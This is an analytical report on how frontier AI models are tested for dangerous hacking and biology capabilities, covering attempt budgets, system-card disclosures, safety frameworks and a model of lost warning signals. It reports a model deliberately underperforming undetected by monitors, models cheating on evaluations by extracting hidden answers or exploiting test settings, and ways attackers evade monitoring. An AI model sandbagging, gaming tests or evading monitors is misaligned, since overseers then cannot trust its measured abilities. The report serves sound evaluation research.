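*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposes a way to estimate how close a model comes to succeeding when it fails every attempt. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert then picks the first action on the list that seems likely to make progress.

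The method counts more help the further down the list the expert has to go. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) gives the amount as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits for picking option i. The first option counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6. To convert the total into an estimate of the model's chance of succeeding alone, the evaluator multiplies 1/(i(i + 1)) over all the steps. If the expert picks the first, third and second options on a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or about 0.7%.

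This number is not a real success rate, because the formula counts at least one bit per step even if every option on the list is good. A model that never needed help on a ten-step task would have an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024, and adding easy steps would lower it further. Another expert might also pick different options.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on tasks where they could measure the true success rate. The estimates had little correlation with the true rate and were consistently too low, which is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

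For tasks with natural stages, Phuong's team used a simpler method: they started the model at each stage and multiplied the estimated success rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a four-stage task on which two Gemini models failed all ten runs at every stage. The reported upper bound on their success rate was below 1 in 2,700. That bound assumes the model must complete the stages in order. When Højmark's team counted any route to the right answer as a success, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of ten tasks.

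The bit count is more useful as a rough measure of how much steering the model needed. A skilled user could provide the same steering, so a low count is a warning about what experts could do with the model's help.

### Does elicitation reveal ability or add it?

If an evaluator spends months on a scaffold or retrains the model, a high score may reflect the evaluator's skill more than the model's. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* concedes part of this objection, calling elicitation "part science, part craft" and describing current methods as often inconsistent and hard to transfer between models and tasks. The usual reply to it is that determined criminals will build scaffolds too.

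The objection is right when a person supplies part of the solution during the attempt, as with the expert's choices or the hints in OpenAI's simulated networks, because those scores measure the person and the model together. The objection applies less to Wei's experiment, in which the model wrote its own advice and produced its own training examples. The researchers still designed the procedure, but other people can copy it, and several of the scaffolds in the 2026 comparisons are open source.

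It is harder to tell whether further training adds ability or mainly makes rare successes more common, though repeated attempts offer a partial test. If it mainly makes rare successes more common, pass@1 should rise a lot while pass@k at large k rises little or even falls. If it adds ability, the trained model should solve tasks that the original fails even after many attempts. Wei's results are mixed. After five training passes through 33 successful attempts, the model did better on new puzzles at every number of attempts tested. After ten passes, it had a higher single-attempt score on the practice puzzles but did worse when it had many attempts, because its answers had become less varied. The experiment used only about a dozen attempts per puzzle, so it could not show whether the original model would eventually have solved the same puzzles as the trained one.

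Some of the gain from training may come from the model becoming familiar with the scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a training method whose gains for one model ranged from 0.6 points in the model's own scaffold to 22.6 in Codex. The model probably already knew how to use its own scaffold, so an evaluator who tested it only in Codex would have mistaken unfamiliarity for lack of ability.

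The reply about determined criminals also has limits, because anyone can download a free scaffold but few attackers have OpenAI's training software and a million dollars for computing. UK AISI uses elicitation experiments to consider what attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power could achieve. Under that approach, the gpt-oss study is evidence about a sophisticated group, and the $36 experiment is closer to what a competent individual could do.

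Someone defending a network faces the same threat whether the ability came from the model or the scaffold. The distinction matters more to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because a scaffold that improves every model equally does not make the new one more dangerous than those already available. The developer also has to allow for future scaffolds. Anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can run it in a scaffold built years later, so the 2025 tests give only a lower bound on what its weights can do.

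## What developers report and what safety frameworks require

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, which describes how they tested it and what they found. Outsiders use these cards to judge whether the developer tried as hard as an attacker would. Some cards now give much more detail than those from mid-2025, but they still leave out many of the settings that can change a result.

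### Attempt budgets in July 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, covered seven developers in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. The institute described Anthropic's reporting on biology and chemistry tests as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed. It also recorded how many attempts the developers reported using.

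| Developer and model | Hacking | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Best of 30 (pass@30) | Best of 5 on long virology tasks (pass@5) | – |
| OpenAI, o3 | Best of 12 (pass@12) | Most common of 32 answers | Often one attempt (pass@1) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
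| DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported | No tests reported |

These budgets would make the companies' hacking scores hard to compare even if the tasks were the same. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would have a 79% chance of solving it at least once in Anthropic's 30 attempts, but a 46% chance in OpenAI's 12.

OpenAI's biology rule graded the most common of 32 answers, which is stricter than best-of-32. If 10 answers were right but 12 gave the same wrong answer, the model failed the question. This rule suits a user who cannot check answers and would go with the most common one, but it would understate the risk from an expert who could recognise the right answer.

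Anthropic and OpenAI both tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The institute found no report from either company that it had trained these versions further for the specific tasks.

### What the 2026 reports disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company rated Critical, its highest level of hacking ability. The table lists the conditions of the hacking tests, with a dash for each detail missing from OpenAI's written description.

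| Test | Attempts per task | Limit per attempt | Tools and scaffold | What counts as success | Cost measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | 5 | – | Debugging tools | Share of 16 abilities shown across all attempts | – |
| ExploitBench with flaws from June–August 2026 | – | – | – | Running the attacker's own code | Output tokens |
| ExploitGym, 869 known flaws | – | Token cap of unstated size, no time limit | Offline | Captured flag, using the intended flaw | Output tokens |
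| SEC-Bench Pro, 183 flaws | – | – | – | Working demonstration of the flaw | – |
| SRE-Bench, 262 compiled versions of 19 programs | 1 and 4 | – | – | All six objectives met | Output tokens |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | – | – | – | Captured flag | – |
| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | – | – | Codex, up to 64 subagents, web access | Working exploit | Hours |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench, 10 challenges | – | – | No internet access | Solved at least once, and average success rate | Cost per success relative to GPT-5.6 Sol |

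Where OpenAI states the number of attempts, it is lower than the 12 used for o3. OpenAI also retired its older hacking puzzles because models had solved nearly all of them, so the smaller budgets do not necessarily mean weaker testing. The card also shows how some scores change with the number of tokens, which is more informative than a score at one limit. It gives no dollar cost for any of the hacking tests.

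Scoring rules also differ, and they matter as much as the number of attempts. ExploitBench pools progress from all five attempts on a flaw. A model that shows four of the 16 abilities in one attempt and a different four in another scores 50%, although neither attempt alone exceeds 25%. A model that runs its own code in any attempt gets full marks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that some of these flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

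ExploitGym would have counted that attempt as a failure, because it requires the model to use the intended flaw and gives no credit for partial progress. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of a particular skill, but it can understate the danger, since a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. OpenAI also kept the test offline and stopped the model from installing software, partly to prevent cheating and escapes from the test environment. An attacker would have no reason to impose either restriction.

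OpenAI's AI research tests include finding bugs that took its own researchers hours or days to fix and improving the training of a small language model within time and computing limits. OpenAI dropped an earlier test after discovering that some of the problems were impossible under the test conditions, which partly explained the low scores.

The biology results include outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra scored 0.728, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.726. But Astra also produced the first response SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both grading criteria. This was not visible in the average score, and a persistent user might need only one good response. SecureBio's experts had doubts about the response's efficiency and reliability, so it was unclear whether it would work in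 practice.

Outside testers also have limited time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the team got access to OpenAI's next flagship model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That was enough time to find that an early version with one layer of safeguards disabled rarely refused requests in the screening-evasion test. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

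Google's reporting has changed since the institute's comparison. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about a page on elicitation in general, another on elicitation for hacking tests, and a shorter passage on tests of harmful manipulation. Later that month, Google introduced a newer model. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art hacking and long-task abilities, so the Argon results may understate what Google's models can do.

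Anthropic often judges new models by comparing them with earlier ones. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on the more capable Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because all three were much worse at hacking than Claude Mythos 5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported results on benchmarks including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. OpenAI also uses both, but comparing the companies' results fairly would require the same version, scoring rule and budget. OpenAI changed its ExploitBench scoring between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which raised scores slightly.

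Comparing two models under the same conditions removes some of the uncertainty about budgets, but not all of it, because one model can be better with a single attempt and the other with many. The conclusion also depends on the older model's assessment being right. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. By the time of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had raised its alignment risk rating from very low to low, citing incidents during hacking evaluations. A mistake about a reference model's ability could carry over to later assessments in the same way.

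### One result with two attempt budgets

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. OpenAI published scores for one attempt and for the best of four.

| Model | One attempt | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |

If the capability threshold were a score of 60%, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it with one attempt and above it with four. The same would be true of GPT-6 Astra at a threshold of 90%. In both cases, the number of attempts would determine the classification, even though the model's abilities were the same.

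OpenAI's description of SRE-Bench includes no such pass mark. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity and write working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Understanding a program without its source code is one skill an attacker might need. Neither 55.9% nor 68.7% would show that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete such attacks, so the extra attempts would not change OpenAI's conclusion.

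With four attempts each, GPT-6 Astra used about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its four attempts together used about as many as one average attempt by Sol. For roughly the same amount of output, a user could get a score of 99.2% from Astra or 55.9% from Sol. A single attempt by Astra also beat four by Sol, as in *CurveShift*.

A time limit could have had more effect on the threshold decision. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to attack a widely used browser and the kernel (core) of an operating system, and supervised it without giving it ideas. The model broke into the operating system within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to produce a working browser attack, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. The model took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version.

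The model would have failed the browser test under a 24-hour limit, and under a 30-hour limit it would have succeeded only against the less protected version. OpenAI would still have had the operating-system attack and other evidence, but a weaker case that the model could attack "many" hardened systems. The model also used up to 64 subagents (copies of itself working on parts of the task) to get these results, so a test with one agent might have needed a much longer limit.

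Irregular's results support the same conclusion. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges in its FrontierCyber suite. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the targets differed. Irregular also ran its tests without internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave the model web access. A developer that relied only on Irregular's tests might have placed GPT-6 Astra below Critical.

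On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved six of the ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 27%. GPT-6 Astra solved nine and averaged 59%. From Sol to Astra, the number of challenges solved at least once rose by half, while the average success rate more than doubled.

### What it takes to rule a danger out

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because its models could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without help. This rule-out argument depends on the tests being likely to reveal the ability if the model had it.

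How much a failure should reassure people depends on how likely the tests were to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If the tests would reveal the ability 90% of the time, a failure reduces that chance to about 4%. If they would reveal it 20% of the time, a failure reduces the chance only to about 26%.

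Weak elicitation makes a test less likely to reveal an ability. An attacker might use a better scaffold, remove the model's refusals or keep trying for weeks. The evaluator needs to match what the relevant attacker could realistically do, or show that the remaining differences would not matter. The budget only has to suit that attacker, so it does not need to be unlimited for every model.

Success needs less of this work, because one success shows that the ability exists, as long as the success is real. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating was counted. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting that as success would overstate the model's software skills, although finding and extracting hidden files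 is also useful for hacking.

Easy tests are often the best way to rule out a danger. If a model cannot do something that every version of an attack requires, it cannot carry out the attack. Anthropic reasoned in 2025 that a model unable to solve the company's basic hacking challenges was unlikely to be much help in real operations against more complex systems. But passing an easy test does not show whether a model can do the harder steps.

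A model that fails a demanding research task might still be able to help with a simpler route to the same harm. OpenAI's tests for Critical biological ability include predicting how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. The company consulted 14 outside experts in setting a provisional threshold, and GPT-6 Astra did not reach it. OpenAI chose the task as a sign of more advanced biological understanding, so failure is evidence that a model lacks that understanding, but it doesn't rule out every dangerous use.

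In another biology test, GPT-6 Astra had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. It scored 0.0%, compared with the 30% threshold OpenAI had previously used. Each set contained exactly one correct protein, so picking one at random would be right about 20% of the time. The model did not know that there was only one, and may have answered in a way that the scoring rule did not reward, so its score shows little about whether it could make useful predictions in a differently designed test. OpenAI retired the test partly because some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct proteins from the name of a setting in the test environment.

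A model could also fail on purpose. When researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. This is not evidence that it did so in the capability tests. But if a model were hiding an ability, a hundred attempts could all fail for the same reason, and the usual confidence bounds would be meaningless. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises this concern about the newer model's slightly lower scores on some biology tests, because OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

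OpenAI handled uncertainty about GPT-6 Astra differently. Before the release, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* warned the public that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability, even though that ability had not been completely demonstrated. Under this approach, a model's failure on a weak test does not justify relaxing precautions, because the model may still be dangerous.

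### When the results do not support the conclusion

Critics of the 2025 reports argued that developers often published strong results and then concluded that the model was safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturated. The company still concluded that its models were only on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices with known biological threats, and it did not explain what result would have changed that conclusion.

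Google DeepMind reasoned that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently or completely help people through the key stages of making a weapon. But a model that helps inconsistently could still be dangerous to a user who can try again. The published evidence was six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Those tests could not show how often a user would get through the difficult stages.

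Anthropic's hacking results had a similar gap. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed. It did not give Opus 4's scores, so readers could not tell how close the model was to a worrying result.

The critics also thought that developers were not trying hard enough to bring out their models' abilities, and there was good evidence for this in some cases:

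- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%.
- METR got a score of 0.51 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic got 0.21 from the same model, and only 0.24 from its successor.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts.

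Anthropic warned that the two sets of scores in the METR comparison were not directly comparable. Google's change is clearer evidence about attempt budgets because Google recalculated its own result. A reader who saw only the first figure might have thought the model was far from useful for AI research.

Anthropic originally planned to count an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. It reasoned that someone could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate until it succeeded much more often. It later reported results from one attempt, as OpenAI did. One attempt is a reasonable measure of how useful a model is in ordinary work. But Anthropic's original reasoning suits a safety test better, because a safety test is partly about what the model could do after further improvement.

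A developer's conclusion may be right even if its published argument is weak. Google's reported hacking scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro were low enough to suggest that the model was below a dangerous level, and developers may have had stronger evidence that they kept private for security reasons. But outsiders cannot give much weight to evidence that nobody outside the company can examine.

Developers have since addressed some of these complaints. For GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI also ran biology tests on a version that used several lines of reasoning in parallel, because the standard version was close to the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations that informed each threshold decision from additional evidence, which partly answers the complaint that readers could not tell which results mattered. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026)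 describes several of the new biology tests, including one based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Models could not have memorised those results, but such a small set can give only a rough estimate.

### What the frameworks and official rules ask for

OpenAI defines its Critical threshold by what a model "can" do, without specifying how many attempts the model may make, how often it must succeed or how much an attack may cost. Read literally, the definition might cover a model that succeeds once in every thousand attempts, provided its successes covered many systems. OpenAI's April 2025 framework is clearer about elicitation. Evaluations should approximate everything that the attacker in the threat model could get from the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version that hardly ever refuses. The company must still decide how many attempts that requires.

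Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels as levels at which, without safeguards, models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause that harm, then looks for "the minimal set of capabilities" that would make it possible. The definition sets no success rate or attempt budget. Google DeepMind says it has published four versions of the framework since May 2024, most recently in April 2026.

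There are good reasons not to set the same attempt budget for every kind of attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that clear thresholds for hacking are hard to set because new flaws keep appearing and developers keep fixing old ones. The right budget also depends on whether the attacker can practise in private. A framework that always required ten attempts would probably underestimate someone searching a copy of a program for flaws and overestimate someone attacking a live network.

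The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to stating what a sound rule-out argument requires. The code is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. For the most capable models, it calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds and tools or by training the model further. This elicitation must at least match what the relevant malicious users could realistically achieve. The code also calls for developers to give evaluators enough computing for long and repeated runs, but it does not specify how long or how many.

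Under the code, developers send their detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may be able to check whether an attempt budget matched the attacker the developer assumed, while the public still sees only the final score.

In its own evaluations, UK AISI raises the budget until the model stops completing new tasks. This is more useful than a fixed number, but AISI doesn't set an attempt budget for developers. Raising the budget this way can also be expensive for the hardest tasks, where scores may still be rising at the largest budget an evaluator can afford.

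The US government has not disclosed how many attempts a model gets on its classified hacking benchmark. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold with ten attempts might miss it with one, and the government would then not ask its developer for early access.

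## How first-try success could remove warning signals

The argument that first-try success would remove warning signals has five steps:

1. People who attempt something difficult and harmful usually fail before they succeed.
2. Their failures leave traces that other people can notice.
3. Overseers, such as the police, a target's security team or an AI company, act on those traces.
4. A reliable AI reduces the number of failures before the first success.
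5. Overseers therefore get less warning, or none.

Records of repeated attempts support the claim about people. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined grant applications, startup companies and 170,350 attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations. In all three, streaks of failure before a success were longer than expected from either luck or steady learning. The study counted an attack as a success if it killed at least one person, which is a crude measure because some groups plant bombs without intending to kill.

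An AI can reduce failures by doing the task itself, as two OpenAI models did in all 23 of their completed runs on Zero Energy. It can also help a person avoid mistakes. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes a possible "AI Lab Coach" that would teach specialised skills and troubleshoot experiments.

How much warning overseers would lose depends on how much of it came from failures in the first place.

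### Four sources of warning

| Signal | Who could see it | Effect of first-try success |
|---|---|---|
| Partial success in tests | Developers and outside evaluators | Little, unless ability rises quickly between tests |
| Repeated requests to an AI model | The company that runs the model | Fewer requests, but some remain |
| Failed attempts in the real world | The target or the police | Removes most of this signal |
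| Recruitment, purchases and other preparation | The police, sellers and acquaintances | None directly |

An AI company can examine each request, and each action by an agent, whether or not the attempt succeeds. Anthropic runs classifiers on individual requests and replies, and also searches large numbers of conversations for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking to biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), only one of these operations involved the company's Fable or Mythos models, and it was a case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The reason could be better safeguards, limited access or misuse that Anthropic did not find.

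An AI company has twenty chances to notice someone who asks for the same dangerous help twenty times, but only one if the first request succeeds. Even so, a single long attack contains many actions that a monitor can check. An attacker can make these actions harder to recognise by splitting the work among several accounts so that each part looks harmless. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to counter this tactic. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the company sees none of their requests.

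*Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. As Taylor summarises it, auditors rely on models not changing their behaviour when they recognise a test. Monitors rely on reasoning that people can read, or on actions that are obviously incriminating. Investigators need logs detailed enough to reproduce what happened. None of these methods requires a failed attempt, although a monitor has less evidence when an attack involves few suspicious actions.

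Monitoring can also come too late. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that AI companies review their internal agents' actions only after the agents have taken them.

Police can often find a plot before anyone attempts an attack. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks, Elicitation and Data Embedding for Secure Environments* (2024) lists the usual phases of a plot as recruitment, training, reconnaissance, obtaining equipment and travelling to the target. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012) identified 35 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011, 28 of them in arrests and seven in an attempted or completed attack. The average plot lasted about 270 days, which gave the police a long time to find it. The sample leaves out plots that fizzled out unnoticed.

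Sometimes an attempt fails because the police already know about it. *Modeling terrorism* (2014), an article from IIASA, a research institute in Austria, describes a man who tried to detonate a van bomb at the New York Federal Reserve Bank in 2012. The bomb was a fake that undercover FBI agents had supplied after months of contact with him.

*Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models how undercover agents detect terror plots. In the model, every plot succeeds unless agents find it first, so there are no failed attempts to serve as warnings. In one example with 30 agents, 100 new plots begin each year and take an average of one year to prepare, and the agents stop 60% of them.

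Under the same equations, the share of plots the agents would stop falls to about 48% if preparation takes six months, and about 18% if it takes one month. AI could therefore weaken this signal by speeding up preparation, even if it made attacks no more reliable. It could also replace human accomplices, any of whom might talk. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* uses exposed secrets, such as the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, to estimate how often insiders give a secret away.

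Preparation for an attack is easiest to detect when the attack needs people or materials. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that making a new bioweapon requires access to a laboratory, whereas an attacker can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. Failed attempts therefore probably provide a larger share of the warning for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

### A simple model of noticed failures

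In this report's own illustrative model, an attacker keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or overseers notice a failure and stop the attacker. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and overseers notice each failure with probability d. They do not notice a successful attempt until the harm occurs.

The first attempt has three possible outcomes. It succeeds with probability p. It fails and overseers notice with probability (1 − p)d. It fails without anyone noticing with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker then starts again in the same position. If N is the chance that overseers notice a failure before the first success, then

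N = (1 − p)d + (1 − p)(1 − d)N

Solving for N gives

N = (1 − p)d / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (p) | N if d = 0.1 | N if d = 0.5 | N if d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |

At a 5% success rate, an attacker would fail 19 times on average before succeeding if nobody intervened. Overseers who notice only one failure in ten would still have a good chance of catching at least one. At 50%, the attacker would fail only once on average, so most of the warning disappears well before the AI succeeds almost every time.

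Better detection of failures can't fully make up for this. N can't exceed 1 − p, because an attacker who succeeds on the first attempt has no failures to notice. At a 95% success rate, overseers who noticed every failure would get a warning only 5% of the time.

When there are many attackers, a higher success rate means that more attacks succeed for each one that a failure exposes. If d is 0.1, a thousand attackers with a 5% success rate produce about 345 successes and 655 exposures. At 95%, they produce about 995 successes and 5 exposures. For a common crime such as data theft, the early successes would also alert people to the problem, but that warning would come too late if a single success would be a catastrophe.

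Reliability could also change who attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that many unreliable techniques have still been worthwhile at scale, in response to the view that attackers may avoid failure-prone AI tools. More reliable tools would therefore matter most to cautious attackers, who are also the least likely to leave a series of failures.

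### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes a constant success rate, but people learn. In the data from Yin and colleagues, a terrorist group's last failure before a success injured more people on average than the first failure in the same streak. If an attacker's success rate started at 5% and doubled after every failure, up to 100%, overseers who notice one failure in ten would have a 26% chance of noticing a failure before the first success, compared with 66% if the attacker never improved. The difference between people and AI would then be smaller.

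Other attackers give up. Yin's team found that roughly as many groups never succeeded as eventually did. Their failures prevented harm even if nobody noticed them. A reliable AI would remove that protection too, and the model does not include this effect.

Overseers may also need more than one failure before they act. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models the detection of disloyal insiders in two stages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale that rises from isolated incidents to consistent patterns across several. If overseers in the simple model acted only after noticing two failures, their chance of acting in time would be N². With d at 0.1, that is 43% at a 5% success rate, 0.8% at 50% and 0.003% at 95%. As attackers become more reliable, overseers who wait for a second failure would therefore lose proportionally more of their warning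 than those who act on the first.

In real attacks, attempts can affect one another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that a partial failure at one step can make the defences at a later step harder to avoid.

The most doubtful assumption is that successful attempts give defenders nothing to notice. Suppose an AI makes 20 visible errors on the way to a first-try success. If defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each error, they have an 88% chance of noticing at least one, which is higher than the 66% chance of detecting an unreliable attacker through failed attempts. If they have only a 1% chance of noticing each error, their chance of noticing at least one falls to 18%.

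Those figures assume that defenders have an independent chance of noticing each error. A company with its security alerts switched off, or with nobody reading them, could miss all 20. Defenders also have to respond before the attack finishes.

Detection may depend on how long an attack takes, even if the attacker makes no errors. *Defense in Depth* (2019) gives the chance of discovery during an attack lasting time t as 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the average time defenders need to find an attacker. If T were 24 hours, defenders would have an 83% chance of detecting an attack that took as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, but a 47% chance at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace.

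### When ability rises quickly between tests

Developers can create their own warnings by testing early and often. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how well this works as AI systems become more dangerous. It places danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in its examples, with a capability threshold at 5. Each test looks for a particular level of danger. A system always fails tests above its true level, but tests at or below that level may miss what it can do. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level any test reveals, so it is a lower bound on the true level.

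How often the tests reveal an ability depends on what the paper calls test sensitivity. If sensitivity has a constant value r, the chance that tests show that a system at level y has passed a threshold at y* is

1 − e^(−r(y − y*))

In the paper's main example, danger rises by one unit per time step. The more sensitive tests detect that a system has crossed the threshold an average of 0.5 steps after it does. Tests a quarter as sensitive take an average of 1.5 steps when they detect the crossing, but almost 10% of the time they never detect it. If evaluators have few tests for danger levels above 6, the less sensitive tests miss the crossing 40% of the time.

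A large jump in capability makes the danger easier to detect once someone runs the tests. With a sensitivity of 0.5, which reproduces the paper's figures for the weaker tests, the tests have a 39% chance of showing that a system one unit past the threshold has crossed it, and an 86% chance for a system four units past. But if one system is at level 4 and the next is at level 9, evaluators never see a system at level 5 or 6, which might have succeeded occasionally, and they lose time they could have used to prepare.

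Bova and colleagues warn that if developers release systems in a few large jumps, evaluators learn less about how danger grows with general ability. The evaluators' estimate of danger can then suddenly fall far below the true level, even after a system has passed the threshold.

The paper's model does not include attempt budgets, but a larger budget would work much like higher sensitivity. Extra attempts give the most warning while a model still fails nearly every time. After the success rate jumps to 95%, a single attempt will usually reveal the capability, but the period of occasional success will have already ended.

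Google DeepMind's framework allows for the gap between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its plan for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The threshold's reliability depends on how accurately the company forecasts progress. Bova's team recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests of more severe dangers, because concentrating on either leaves evaluators open to surprise.

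The paper's numbers are illustrative. The model assumes that tests never give false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI systems, and concluded that the results did not translate directly into values for test sensitivity. The paper therefore shows how tests could miss a danger, but not how often they do.

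### Rehearsal, defence and ignored warnings

People can also rehearse an attack in private, so some of their failures may give overseers no warning. If eight in ten of a human attacker's failures are private, and overseers notice one in ten of the rest, the chance d that they notice any given failure is only 0.02. At a 5% success rate, overseers would have a 28% chance of noticing in time, so a reliable AI could remove at most 28 percentage points of warning. If none of the failures were private, it could remove up to 66.

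This objection is strong for attacks on software that anyone can download. It is weaker for attacks on a network that the attacker cannot copy, and for laboratory work, where even a private rehearsal needs equipment and materials.

Reliable models also help defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that AI can find software flaws faster and automate fixing them. In the simple model, fixing flaws lowers p and better monitoring raises d. If defenders reduced an attacker's success rate from 95% to 50%, and noticed half of all failures instead of one in ten, their chance of noticing in time would rise from 0.5% to 33%. Lowering p matters more, because an attacker has to fail before defenders can notice the failure. But attackers would still succeed at close to the original rate against an organisation that is slow to install fixes.

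Overseers may also ignore the failures they notice. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that when an early incident has no serious consequences, people tend to conclude that the danger was overblown. Bova and colleagues describe how developers under deadline pressure dismiss the first warnings from testing as false alarms and then look for reasons to justify doing so. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that even when warnings get attention, they may not produce a solution in time.

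If overseers acted on only a quarter of the failures they noticed, their chance of stopping an attacker with a 5% success rate would fall from 66% to 32%. First-try success would then remove less protection than if overseers acted on every failure they noticed. But overseers can learn to take failures more seriously, and an ignored failure may leave a record that investigators can use later. An attacker who succeeds on the first try leaves no record of failure.

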